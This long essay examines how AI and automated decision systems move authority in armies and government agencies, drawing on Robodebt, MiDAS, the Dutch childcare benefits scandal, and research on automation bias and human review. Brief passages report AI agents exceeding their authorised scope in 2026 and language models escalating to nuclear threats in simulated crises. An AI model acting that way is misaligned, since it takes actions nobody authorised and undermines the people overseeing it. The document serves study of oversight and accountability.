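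The helicopters were useful because an officer overhead could see things that jungle hid from the troops and could send help. But a general could hover over only one fight at a time, which protected most subordinates from interference. Video links removed the need to fly but not this limit on attention. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, describes a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone footage, ordered the strike himself and even chose the size of the bomb. His other subordinates presumably had less of his attention during that time.

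AI could weaken that protection. Software that monitors every video feed could alert a commander to the one platoon in 64 that has left its planned route. The commander could then overrule the lieutenant within seconds, perhaps without knowing that the planned route was under fire. A commander who is able to step in might also delegate more willingly. But lieutenants who expect to be overruled may learn to wait for orders, a habit that mission command tries to prevent.

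Software that drafts orders could make them longer, as happened with the daily guidance in one Army exercise. Short orders suit mission command and save a tired staff writing, but software removes the second reason to keep them short. A platoon leader who receives a purpose and 40 detailed instructions has less freedom than one who receives only the purpose, even if nobody intended that.

Faster staff work can also give subordinates more freedom, as at Fort Polk, where early orders left the battalions time to plan and rehearse for themselves.

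Central control is sometimes better. In the first days of a blockade, for example, a president has good reason to want a say in whether a lieutenant opens fire. Van Creveld's preference for independent units is more convincing once a battle has begun and speed matters more than restraint.

### A platoon without a radio

A unit that loses contact with headquarters cannot ask for guidance, so until now it has had to rely on its last orders and its leader's training. A model running on the unit's own computers could give the leader some of the knowledge that headquarters staff used to provide, for example by comparing routes, estimating how long the ammunition will last or translating captured documents.

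AI can keep front-line troops informed in combat only if the software runs on hardware the unit has with it. Jamming would have cut the brigade at Fort Polk off from its cloud-based tools. The front line of an army that depends on such tools would be well informed in peacetime exercises but not under jamming, when units most need to act independently.

A local model also has no information about what other units have decided since the radios failed, so two battalions with excellent software might each plan to use the same bridge at dawn. Under mission command, commanders deal with this partly by settling boundaries and priorities in advance, and units with AI would still need those.

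Headquarters may still control a platoon that has a computer in its own vehicle. Before the radios fail, headquarters could load a rule that forbids crossing the river without approval. If the software only gives advice, the platoon leader can ignore the rule and answer for it later. If the software also controls the unit's drones, it might block them from crossing, and the general's decision would bind the platoon even though nobody could reach the general to ask for an exception.

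### One instruction, every claim

Ministries do not face jamming, and their central rules already govern many front-line decisions. But when the DWP sends out a memo, its decision makers still have to read it, and some may misunderstand it or apply it selectively. If AI agents decided the claims, an official at headquarters could change one instruction and every claim decided that afternoon would follow it.

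This could be an improvement. Claimants at every office would benefit from a favourable court ruling on the same day, and staff like those in Boston could not defeat a housing rule by losing files. But a minister would no longer need the cooperation of hundreds of offices to change who gets paid, which would concentrate power even when the new rule is lawful and sensible.

Automation may not move power to the minister. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) studied Dutch agencies that had automated student grants and traffic fines. They argued that discretion had passed from front-line officials to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into software. These people may be middle-ranking lawyers, programmers or contractors unknown to voters and claimants.

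Language models could shift this power again. Because they accept instructions in ordinary language, a minister's private office could write a rule without waiting for programmers. If the rule is vague, though, the model's training will partly determine how it handles cases the rule doesn't clearly cover, which gives the company that trained it some influence.

A ministry could instead use AI to help its clerks decide more cases themselves. Suppose a claimant misses a medical examination because of illness and a late letter. An AI assistant could find earlier rulings on both points, and the clerk could decide whether there was good cause without consulting anyone. But if the assistant also recommends a refusal, and the clerk needs a team leader's approval to disagree, headquarters' software will in practice decide many more of the cases, even though the clerk sees the same rulings.

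### Permissions matter more than computers

The direction therefore depends less on how capable the AI is than on a few choices that the people buying it can make.

| Choice | Moves decisions up | Keeps decisions at the front line |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the live picture | Senior people watch every unit or case | They see what they need for coordination, and can request more |
| Who may reject a recommendation | Only a superior, or staff with a superior's approval | The person handling the case, who records the reason |
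| Who may change the instructions | Headquarters, for every case at once | Local offices too, within limits set by law |
| Where the software runs | On a central service | On local computers that work without a connection |

The right to reject a recommendation probably matters most. Better information is of little use to a clerk or lieutenant who isn't allowed to act on it, and those with that authority can often manage with poor information. In armies, access to a live view of operations matters almost as much, because a commander who can see a mistake in progress will find it hard not to intervene. In ministries, the power to change instructions may matter more than live access, since few ministers want to watch individual claims.

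Choices about how to use AI may favour the top, because people at the top usually make them. The UAE Cabinet's AI Advisor monitors how ministries carry out decisions, and the Pentagon designed Agent Network to present options to commanders. Both systems could still pass useful information down. But a leader who buys software to see more and respond faster has little reason to limit its use unless law or strong doctrine requires it.

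An organisation can check whether decisions are moving up or down by counting how many cases front-line staff refer to superiors and how many front-line decisions superiors reverse. If staff refer fewer cases and superiors do not reverse more decisions, authority has probably moved down. The organisation should also count how often staff reject the software's advice. If a clerk never refers a case and never rejects the advice, whoever writes the software's instructions may be making the clerk's decisions.

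## How automated state decisions fail

In the Dutch agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied, decisions passed from officials to system designers over about thirty years. Until the mid-1960s, officials at the State Student Grants Department judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and set the amount. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing.

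At first, computers only stored students' details and printed letters. Printing letters required a fixed list of outcomes, so the department had to standardise how officials reached those outcomes, and then which facts they collected. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks just typed in students' forms, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency took parents' incomes from tax records.

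| Stage | What most officials do | Where discretion lies |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Judge each case | With the official, under a superior who signs off |
| Screen-level | Fill in screens and accept the computer's decision | Mostly in the software, with a little left to the official |
| System-level | Design and link systems, and answer complaints | With the lawyers and designers who turn the law into software |

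The designers of an automated system still have to decide what a vague term in the law means, and their interpretation applies to everybody. The designers of the student-grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have misjudged only his or her own applicants.

Discretion can also disappear altogether. Dutch drivers could once sometimes get a lower fine if they proved that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the legislature replaced individual judgement with fixed fines, which cameras and computers could impose, and prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine because of a missing sign.

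### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid, some of them as far back as 2010. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". It worked roughly as follows:

1. Software compared the income that a person had reported every fortnight with the yearly figure held by the tax office.
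2. If the two did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.
4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded the difference.

The error was in the third step, because benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student claims a benefit for half the year while earning nothing, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, the software calculates an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit and issues a demand for A$3,900 that the student does not owe. Peter Whiteford, who studied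 averaging for the royal commission that investigated the scheme, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, since the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The third step also reversed the burden of proof. A government normally has to show that a debt exists, but here people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

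The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging against everyone else. Because the department did not appeal, no higher court had to consider the method.

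Ministers and officials chose the averaging formula, which the software applied correctly. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who had helped to launch the scheme as social services minister, testified that officials had told him averaging was established practice. Holmes rejected this evidence as untrue, according to the Goulburn Post, and Morrison disputed her findings about him. The report also criticised the information commissioner and the ombudsman, whose offices are supposed to catch such failures (barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023)). The department had its full hierarchy throughout, so layers of officials do not stop an unlawful scheme if those officials would rather please a minister.

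### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud and add a penalty of four times the disputed sum.

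Claimants who later sued alleged that MiDAS also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. Someone who truthfully reported no income for a week without work could then appear to have lied. If the claimants were right, Michigan made much the same mistake as Australia, but it led to findings of fraud as well as debts.

MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate matches the count in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) if the review covered a little over 21,000 cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93 per cent applied to cases that the computer had decided, so the error rate may have been lower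 in the other 32,000. A separate check of appeals, also reported by Open Minds, upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but both checks suggest that the great majority of the accusations were false.

Claimants and local journalists exposed the errors, and in autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the software's findings, FOX 17 (2016) reported. The errors lasted so long partly because the state, as its auditor found, had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many missed the deadline to appeal. Judging the software by the number of successful appeals would therefore have badly underestimated its errors. Officials had also chosen to treat silence as evidence of fraud and to impose penalties before anyone had looked at the case.

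### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax office works out later what they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Its developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with ones they considered incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Low-scoring applications went through automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who was not told the reasons for the score, and the tax office suspended the parents' benefits.

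The official could label the parents as fraudsters even for a small mistake, such as missing a signature or paying their share of the costs late. The tax office could then demand the whole benefit back. For childcare costing €15,000 a year, a poor family that received 96 per cent of the cost would owe €14,400, while a rich family that received a third would owe €5,000. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments.

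Tens of thousands of parents suffered under these rules, and 42,000 had come forward by mid-2021. One family's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as penalties mounted, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). It also reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts.

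The model caused only part of this harm. Amnesty International focuses on the model's use of citizenship, which Amnesty considers racial profiling, although the Dutch government denied that this made nationality a risk factor. Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The practice of reclaiming the full benefit over a small mistake would also have ruined families whom officials had selected by hand.

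Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble, and the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The tax office still refused to tell parents what they had done wrong. It had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason not to look for its own mistakes. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), also blamed the cabinet for poor laws, members of parliament for passing them and demanding a tough approach, and the administrative courts for failing to protect people. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

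### Twenty thousand mistakes at once

A 2 per cent error rate means 20,000 wrong decisions in a million cases, whether people or software make them. The harm differs because officials make many different mistakes, whereas one faulty rule wrongs everyone it affects in the same way on the same day. If officials or software decide the same million claims every month, a year's errors might look like this:

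| | Officials make scattered mistakes | One rule is wrong for 2% of claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in the year | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| People wronged at least once | About 215,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions for each person wronged | 1.1 on average | 12 |

Most households can survive one missed payment, but few poor households can survive twelve. A faulty rule also tends to harm people who have something in common, such as irregular work. Moving to another office does not help them if every office uses the same software. They may all appeal in the same month, and a tribunal that hears a few thousand cases a year would need years to deal with them.

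When an offence is rare, even software that is usually right can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 5,000 of a million claims are fraudulent, and the software flags all of them but also flags 2 per cent of the 995,000 honest ones. It classifies 98 per cent of claims correctly, but 19,900 of its 24,900 flags, about four in five, are false. The software may still be useful for choosing which cases to investigate, but if an agency treats each flag as proof, most of the people it punishes will be innocent.

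One faulty rule is easier to fix than thousands of separate mistakes. Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was wrong, it could reduce all debts calculated that way to zero, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Dutch victims have waited much longer, partly because their cases mixed software, officials' judgements and several agencies. An agency can also limit the damage by trying a new rule on 1 per cent of cases first. If the full rollout would wrong 20,000 people, the trial would wrong about 200.

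### Officials make mistakes too

The old student-grants department treated some applicants unfairly. Its officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and its head refused grants to students he had seen arriving by car. Police officers decided whether to warn or fine a speeding driver partly by the impression the driver made. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies which found that decisions were legally much sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much, so keeping an official involved does not necessarily improve decisions.

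Officials can also be slow. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, reported that Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them. This was partly due to software, which opens and closes many of these cases by rule. But a claimant who waits two years for a careful official may be worse off than one who gets a quick wrong answer and a quick appeal.

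The choice between officials and software therefore depends on which makes fewer serious mistakes in the same kind of case, and on how easily people can get those mistakes corrected. It also depends on whom a mistake would hurt. Estonia's software offers families benefits, and a mistaken offer mostly costs the state money. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax office took money from people who often had little. A cautious agency could let software approve claims and leave accusations to officials, provided it did not later make claimants repay money it had approved by mistake.

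### From fixed rules to AI agents

An AI agent might have spotted the mistake in the Australian student's case. It could have seen in the records that the student had one job, starting halfway through the year, and asked the employer for the dates. Because agents can read letters and payslips, they should make fewer of the mistakes that come from applying fixed rules without context.

They would not correct a bad policy, though. If officials told an agent to treat an unanswered letter as proof of a debt, better reading would not help people who never received the letter. An agent judged by the money it recovered might find more technical faults in parents' files than the Dutch officials did. The agency could also run it on every file in the country, so even a low error rate would still affect many people.

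Agents add the problem of inconsistency. An agent may decide the same case differently on two occasions, or after a small change in wording. Random mistakes resemble those of officials, but if the mistakes fall mainly on people who write poorly in the official language, the same group suffers repeatedly, with no written rule to explain why. A supplier's update could also change thousands of decisions overnight without any change in the law.

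This makes agents harder to challenge. Anyone can check a division by 26, and Whiteford could explain from the formula alone whom it would harm. An agent can write a fluent explanation for each decision, which Dutch parents did not receive, but the explanation may not describe what produced the result. Inspectors would have to experiment instead. For example, they could give the agent the same thousand files twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and count how many decisions changed. That test is much easier to run on software than on an official, who would soon notice the repeated files.

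Agents can also take actions nobody asked for. In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope on several occasions, in one case on an Australian government portal. Robodebt's formula could fail only by producing wrong numbers, but an agency that uses agents also has to restrict which systems they can reach.

### Escalation in simulated crises

A state cannot undo a missile strike the way it can refund a wrongful debt. No army has published a record of AI agents handling a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models of the time tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models, which he describes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

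GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose their actions simultaneously and in secret, and the actions did not have to match the announcements. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

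No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, which would be 20 of the 21, and that 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. But the university's text says that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and that tactical use was less common. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) follows Payne's version. In both versions, the models readily made nuclear threats, and full-scale nuclear war was rare.

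GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and won none of them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75 per cent. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

There are good reasons not to treat these percentages as forecasts. The games had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting, and the accidents were designed to add some escalation. Nobody in the simulation could die, and the models may have treated it as fiction. Payne's 21 games involved only three models. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not fully explain the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

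A comparison with people playing the same games would also help. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's framing strongly affected them. This weakens the objection that any player would have escalated, but the study used older models and a different game.

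*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will matter mainly because it changes how people think about escalation, not because machines will decide to launch. This is a fair objection to reading Payne's games as a preview of automated war, but AI advice can be dangerous too. If an agent gives a commander three options in seconds and all of them escalate the crisis, the commander has to think of an alternative before the deadline, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might suggest one.

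## Whether human review keeps decisions in human hands

A commander who dislikes all three options an agent offers can still reject them, and almost everyone in this debate, from Ilves and colleagues to Richards and Arrington, relies on someone to do so. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, but doubts that it is enough to preserve accountability.

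Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The more demanding policies call for "meaningful" review, which usually means that the reviewer understands the system, can overrule it and does not simply defer to it. Green found little evidence that people can do this reliably. A reviewer would need at least:

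- time to examine the case as well as the recommendation
- information that did not come from the system, such as a claimant's payslips or the original drone video
- enough skill to do the task without help, and some knowledge of where the system tends to fail
- authority to change the result
- no penalty for disagreeing

If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. The Dutch officials who checked high-scoring childcare applications could clear the parents, but did not know the reasons for the scores. The penalty for overruling the software can be subtle. An official who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software, as a player did in the Army War College's war game.

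### Seventy-two seconds

Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure. U.S. Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, and Probasco explains that a decision here means choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people share the work, as in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, each decision gets 72 seconds of one person's attention (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). If three of the 20 have to judge each target in turn, each of them has 24 seconds.

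An officer who approves 30 targets an hour has 120 seconds for each, and one who approves 80 has 45 seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to open the file and read the recommendation, the time left for thinking falls from 90 seconds to 15. Increasing the pace less than threefold therefore cuts the time for thinking about each target to a sixth.

These averages may be too pessimistic, because many decisions are easy. If the 20 people could dismiss 900 of the 1,000 targets in ten seconds each, they would have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. But they would have to recognise the hard cases within those ten seconds, and a hospital that the software has labelled a warehouse may look like an easy one. The 1,000 figure is also a goal that the Army may never reach.

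Faster software increases the pressure on the reviewer even if nobody sets a quota. In the first Scarlet Dragon trial, in late 2020, passing one target's data from the corps to a Marine missile unit took 743 minutes, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By 2024 it took less than one minute. Ten minutes of careful review would have added about 1 per cent to the 2020 time but would now make up most of the total, so anyone trying to speed up the process further would look first at the reviewer.

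Civil agencies face similar pressure. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee algorithms often have tight schedules and many cases, according to the university's Ford School (2025). An office that decides a million claims a month would need about 167,000 hours, or almost 1,300 people, to spend ten minutes on each. It would need about 130 people to spend one minute on each, but few of them could read a claimant's letters and payslips in that time.

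### What people do with a machine's advice

Reviewers can trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. In 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because the system misidentified the aircraft and crews relied by default on its automated settings. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

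Expertise does not fully protect people from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, looked at accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

A little knowledge of AI may make reviewers rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which might be wrong, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those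 with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make a ministry's reviewers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials, where participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9 per cent of the time. These figures appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of about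 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the public treated the two much the same. Military training may explain this, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public did. They were better at the task too, with 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background.

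The study also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials. This figure is a poor measure of distrust, because the totals suggest that it includes many trials in which people's first answer already agreed with the advice, so they had nothing to change.

The experiment may underestimate automation bias in real offices. Participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, while officials often see the recommendation first. Agencies could also hide the recommendation until the official has made a judgement, but they would lose most of the time the software saves.

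The advice in both aircraft experiments was scripted, whereas a language model can explain its advice persuasively. The nearest test of such advice comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the others 85 per cent, although all 44 had trained in using AI. No group worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

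Public officials may be harder to mislead. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so they found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which the researchers call selective adherence. A reviewer who behaves this way would correct the software's mistakes for some groups but not for others.

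Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. They ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which they think made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials who use algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement. Some ignored the tool, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence about deference, because officials may not notice when they defer or may not want to admit it.

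Green is therefore a little too pessimistic if he means reviewers are useless. The section chiefs at Fort Polk caught the software's errors, but they were experts with hours to check each order and the authority to change it. His criticism applies much more strongly to an official who has a minute per case and sees only the software's summary. He also warns that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable, and lets agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer when the system fails.

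Better software can make its remaining mistakes harder for a reviewer to catch. A research review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented figures, that software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 70 of them. A better version makes only ten, but the reviewer has stopped expecting mistakes and catches two. The public is better off, with eight uncorrected mistakes instead of 30. But the reviewer may also miss a faulty update or an unlawful instruction, the rare cases people most want a human to catch.

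### When a second signature adds nothing

An organisation that removes a layer usually also removes a check. Suppose that software makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, and that a reviewer who examines a case properly has an even chance of catching the mistake. The number that get through depends on how the reviewers treat one another's work:

| How reviewers behave | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Five reviewers |
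|---|---|---|---|
| Each examines every case afresh | 500 | 250 | 31 |
| The first examines every case, later ones only one in ten | 500 | 475 | 407 |
| Each relies on the others and examines only one in ten | 500 (nobody to rely on) | 903 | 774 |

If each reviewer examines every case independently and misses half the mistakes, cutting five reviewers to two lets through eight times as many mistakes. If later reviewers mostly trust the first, the same cut makes little difference. If the first reviewer is also less careful because others will check the case later, five reviewers do worse than one who knows that nobody else will check it.

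Reviewers are most useful when they know different things. In the river crossing, the corps staff knows what the neighbouring formations are doing and the platoon leader can see the bank, so each might notice a mistake the other would miss. But if a team leader, an office manager and a director all read the same AI-written summary of Sandy's claim, an error that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. Similarly, the army could keep all five levels of command and still lose much of their value as checks if they all relied on the same summary.

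An agency therefore has reason to check whether a layer of review catches anything before removing it. It could count how often the second reviewer changes a decision that the first approved. If that almost never happens, either the first reviewer makes few mistakes or the second is not checking. The agency could find out which by planting cases with known mistakes. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

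### Alternatives to reviewing every case

An agency could instead examine a small random sample carefully. The office with a million claims a month could spend an hour on each of 300 claims, which would take two or three people. If a fault affects one claim in 100, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected claim. Such a check would probably have exposed Michigan's MiDAS software within days, because most of its fraud findings were wrong.

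Sampling works less well for rare faults and irreversible decisions. The office would need to examine about 30,000 claims to have the same chance of including one affected by a fault that occurs in one claim in 10,000. It could sample more heavily from groups whose claims software often gets wrong, such as people with irregular work. But sampling helps people outside the sample only if the agency finds the fault and corrects their cases too, and it can't correct a mistaken strike that has killed someone.

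Reviewing only high-stakes cases gives people more time for each one. If 50 of an hour's 1,000 targeting decisions get full review, 20 reviewers have 24 minutes for each. However, someone has to decide which cases are high-stakes. If the software sorts them and mistakes a bus for a tank in an empty field, it will class that case as routine. An office may also treat a small cut in benefits as routine when it is serious for the household. A legislature could prevent some of these mistakes by requiring review of all decisions of certain kinds, such as accusations of fraud or attacks on people, whatever the software's score.

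Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in the use of lethal force. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI accepts that autonomous weapons have advantages when decisions must be fast or communications fail, but argues that in these same conditions fragile AI models are most dangerous, operators are most prone to automation bias and no human can step in. A law that requires human involvement would therefore be hardest to follow where ARI thinks it is most needed. An army could comply by not using autonomous weapons in those conditions, but it would give up some of their military value.

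A second AI system could check the first and send disagreements to a person. Suppose each wrongly decides 2 per cent of a million claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 400 claims, and people review about 39,000 disagreements. If the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 10,000 wrong decisions go unnoticed.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. For mistakes in sums and dates, a simple program that checks only those might therefore be a better second check than another language model. Neither check would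 catch an unlawful rule that officials had given to both the original system and the checker.

Agencies can also let decisions take effect and correct them on appeal. This is cheap, and it brings in the person affected, who usually knows more about their own household than any official does. But if 20,000 people receive a wrong decision and 5 per cent of them appeal, at least 19,000 mistakes remain. Those who do not appeal may be ill, or may never have received the letter. Appeals work better if the agency waits for the tribunal's ruling before collecting a disputed debt and then applies that ruling to everyone in the same position, which the department behind Robodebt did not do.

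Green proposes putting the main safeguard before adoption. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An army could hardly publish how it checks its targets, but a parliamentary committee could examine the evidence in private. A trial with planted mistakes, run under the workload that reviewers would really have, would be useful evidence. An agency that later removed a layer would need to repeat the trial, because the remaining reviewers would have more cases and fewer colleagues to catch what they missed.

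## Who answers for an automated decision

When reviewers miss a mistake, the person it harms needs someone to explain the decision, someone who can change it, and often someone to pay for the damage. If an official decided the case, that person can at least start with the official, but if an AI agent decided it, they may find that nobody is accountable for the decision, even though several people are accountable for the system.

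Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of Dutch student grants, defines accountability narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain its conduct, the forum questions and judges it, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, resignation or bad publicity. The forum may also block or amend the decision. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually can't enforce their findings, so they depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

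For Bovens, supplying information counts as accountability only if consequences may follow. Openness isn't enough either, because it doesn't oblige any particular body to examine the information. Nor does keeping an AI agent's logs create that obligation.

Suppose an agent ends Sandy's Universal Credit award and she appeals.

| Stage | What still works | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The department can explain why it uses the agent and how it tested it | Nobody may know why the agent ended this award |
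| Questioning | The tribunal can question officials, who can run the agent again | The agent's new answers may not match what produced the decision |
| Judgement | The tribunal can judge whether the outcome is lawful | It is harder to judge whether anyone was careless |
| Consequences | The tribunal can restore the award | Punishing software is pointless, so any penalty falls on people who did not decide the case |

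A legislature can fix the last stage by naming a person who will face the consequences. The first stage is harder, because being named does not help someone understand why the agent acted as it did. Agents can also make it harder to know whom to name. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed often said it was difficult to assign responsibility for digital projects that cross departments.

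### The responsibility gap

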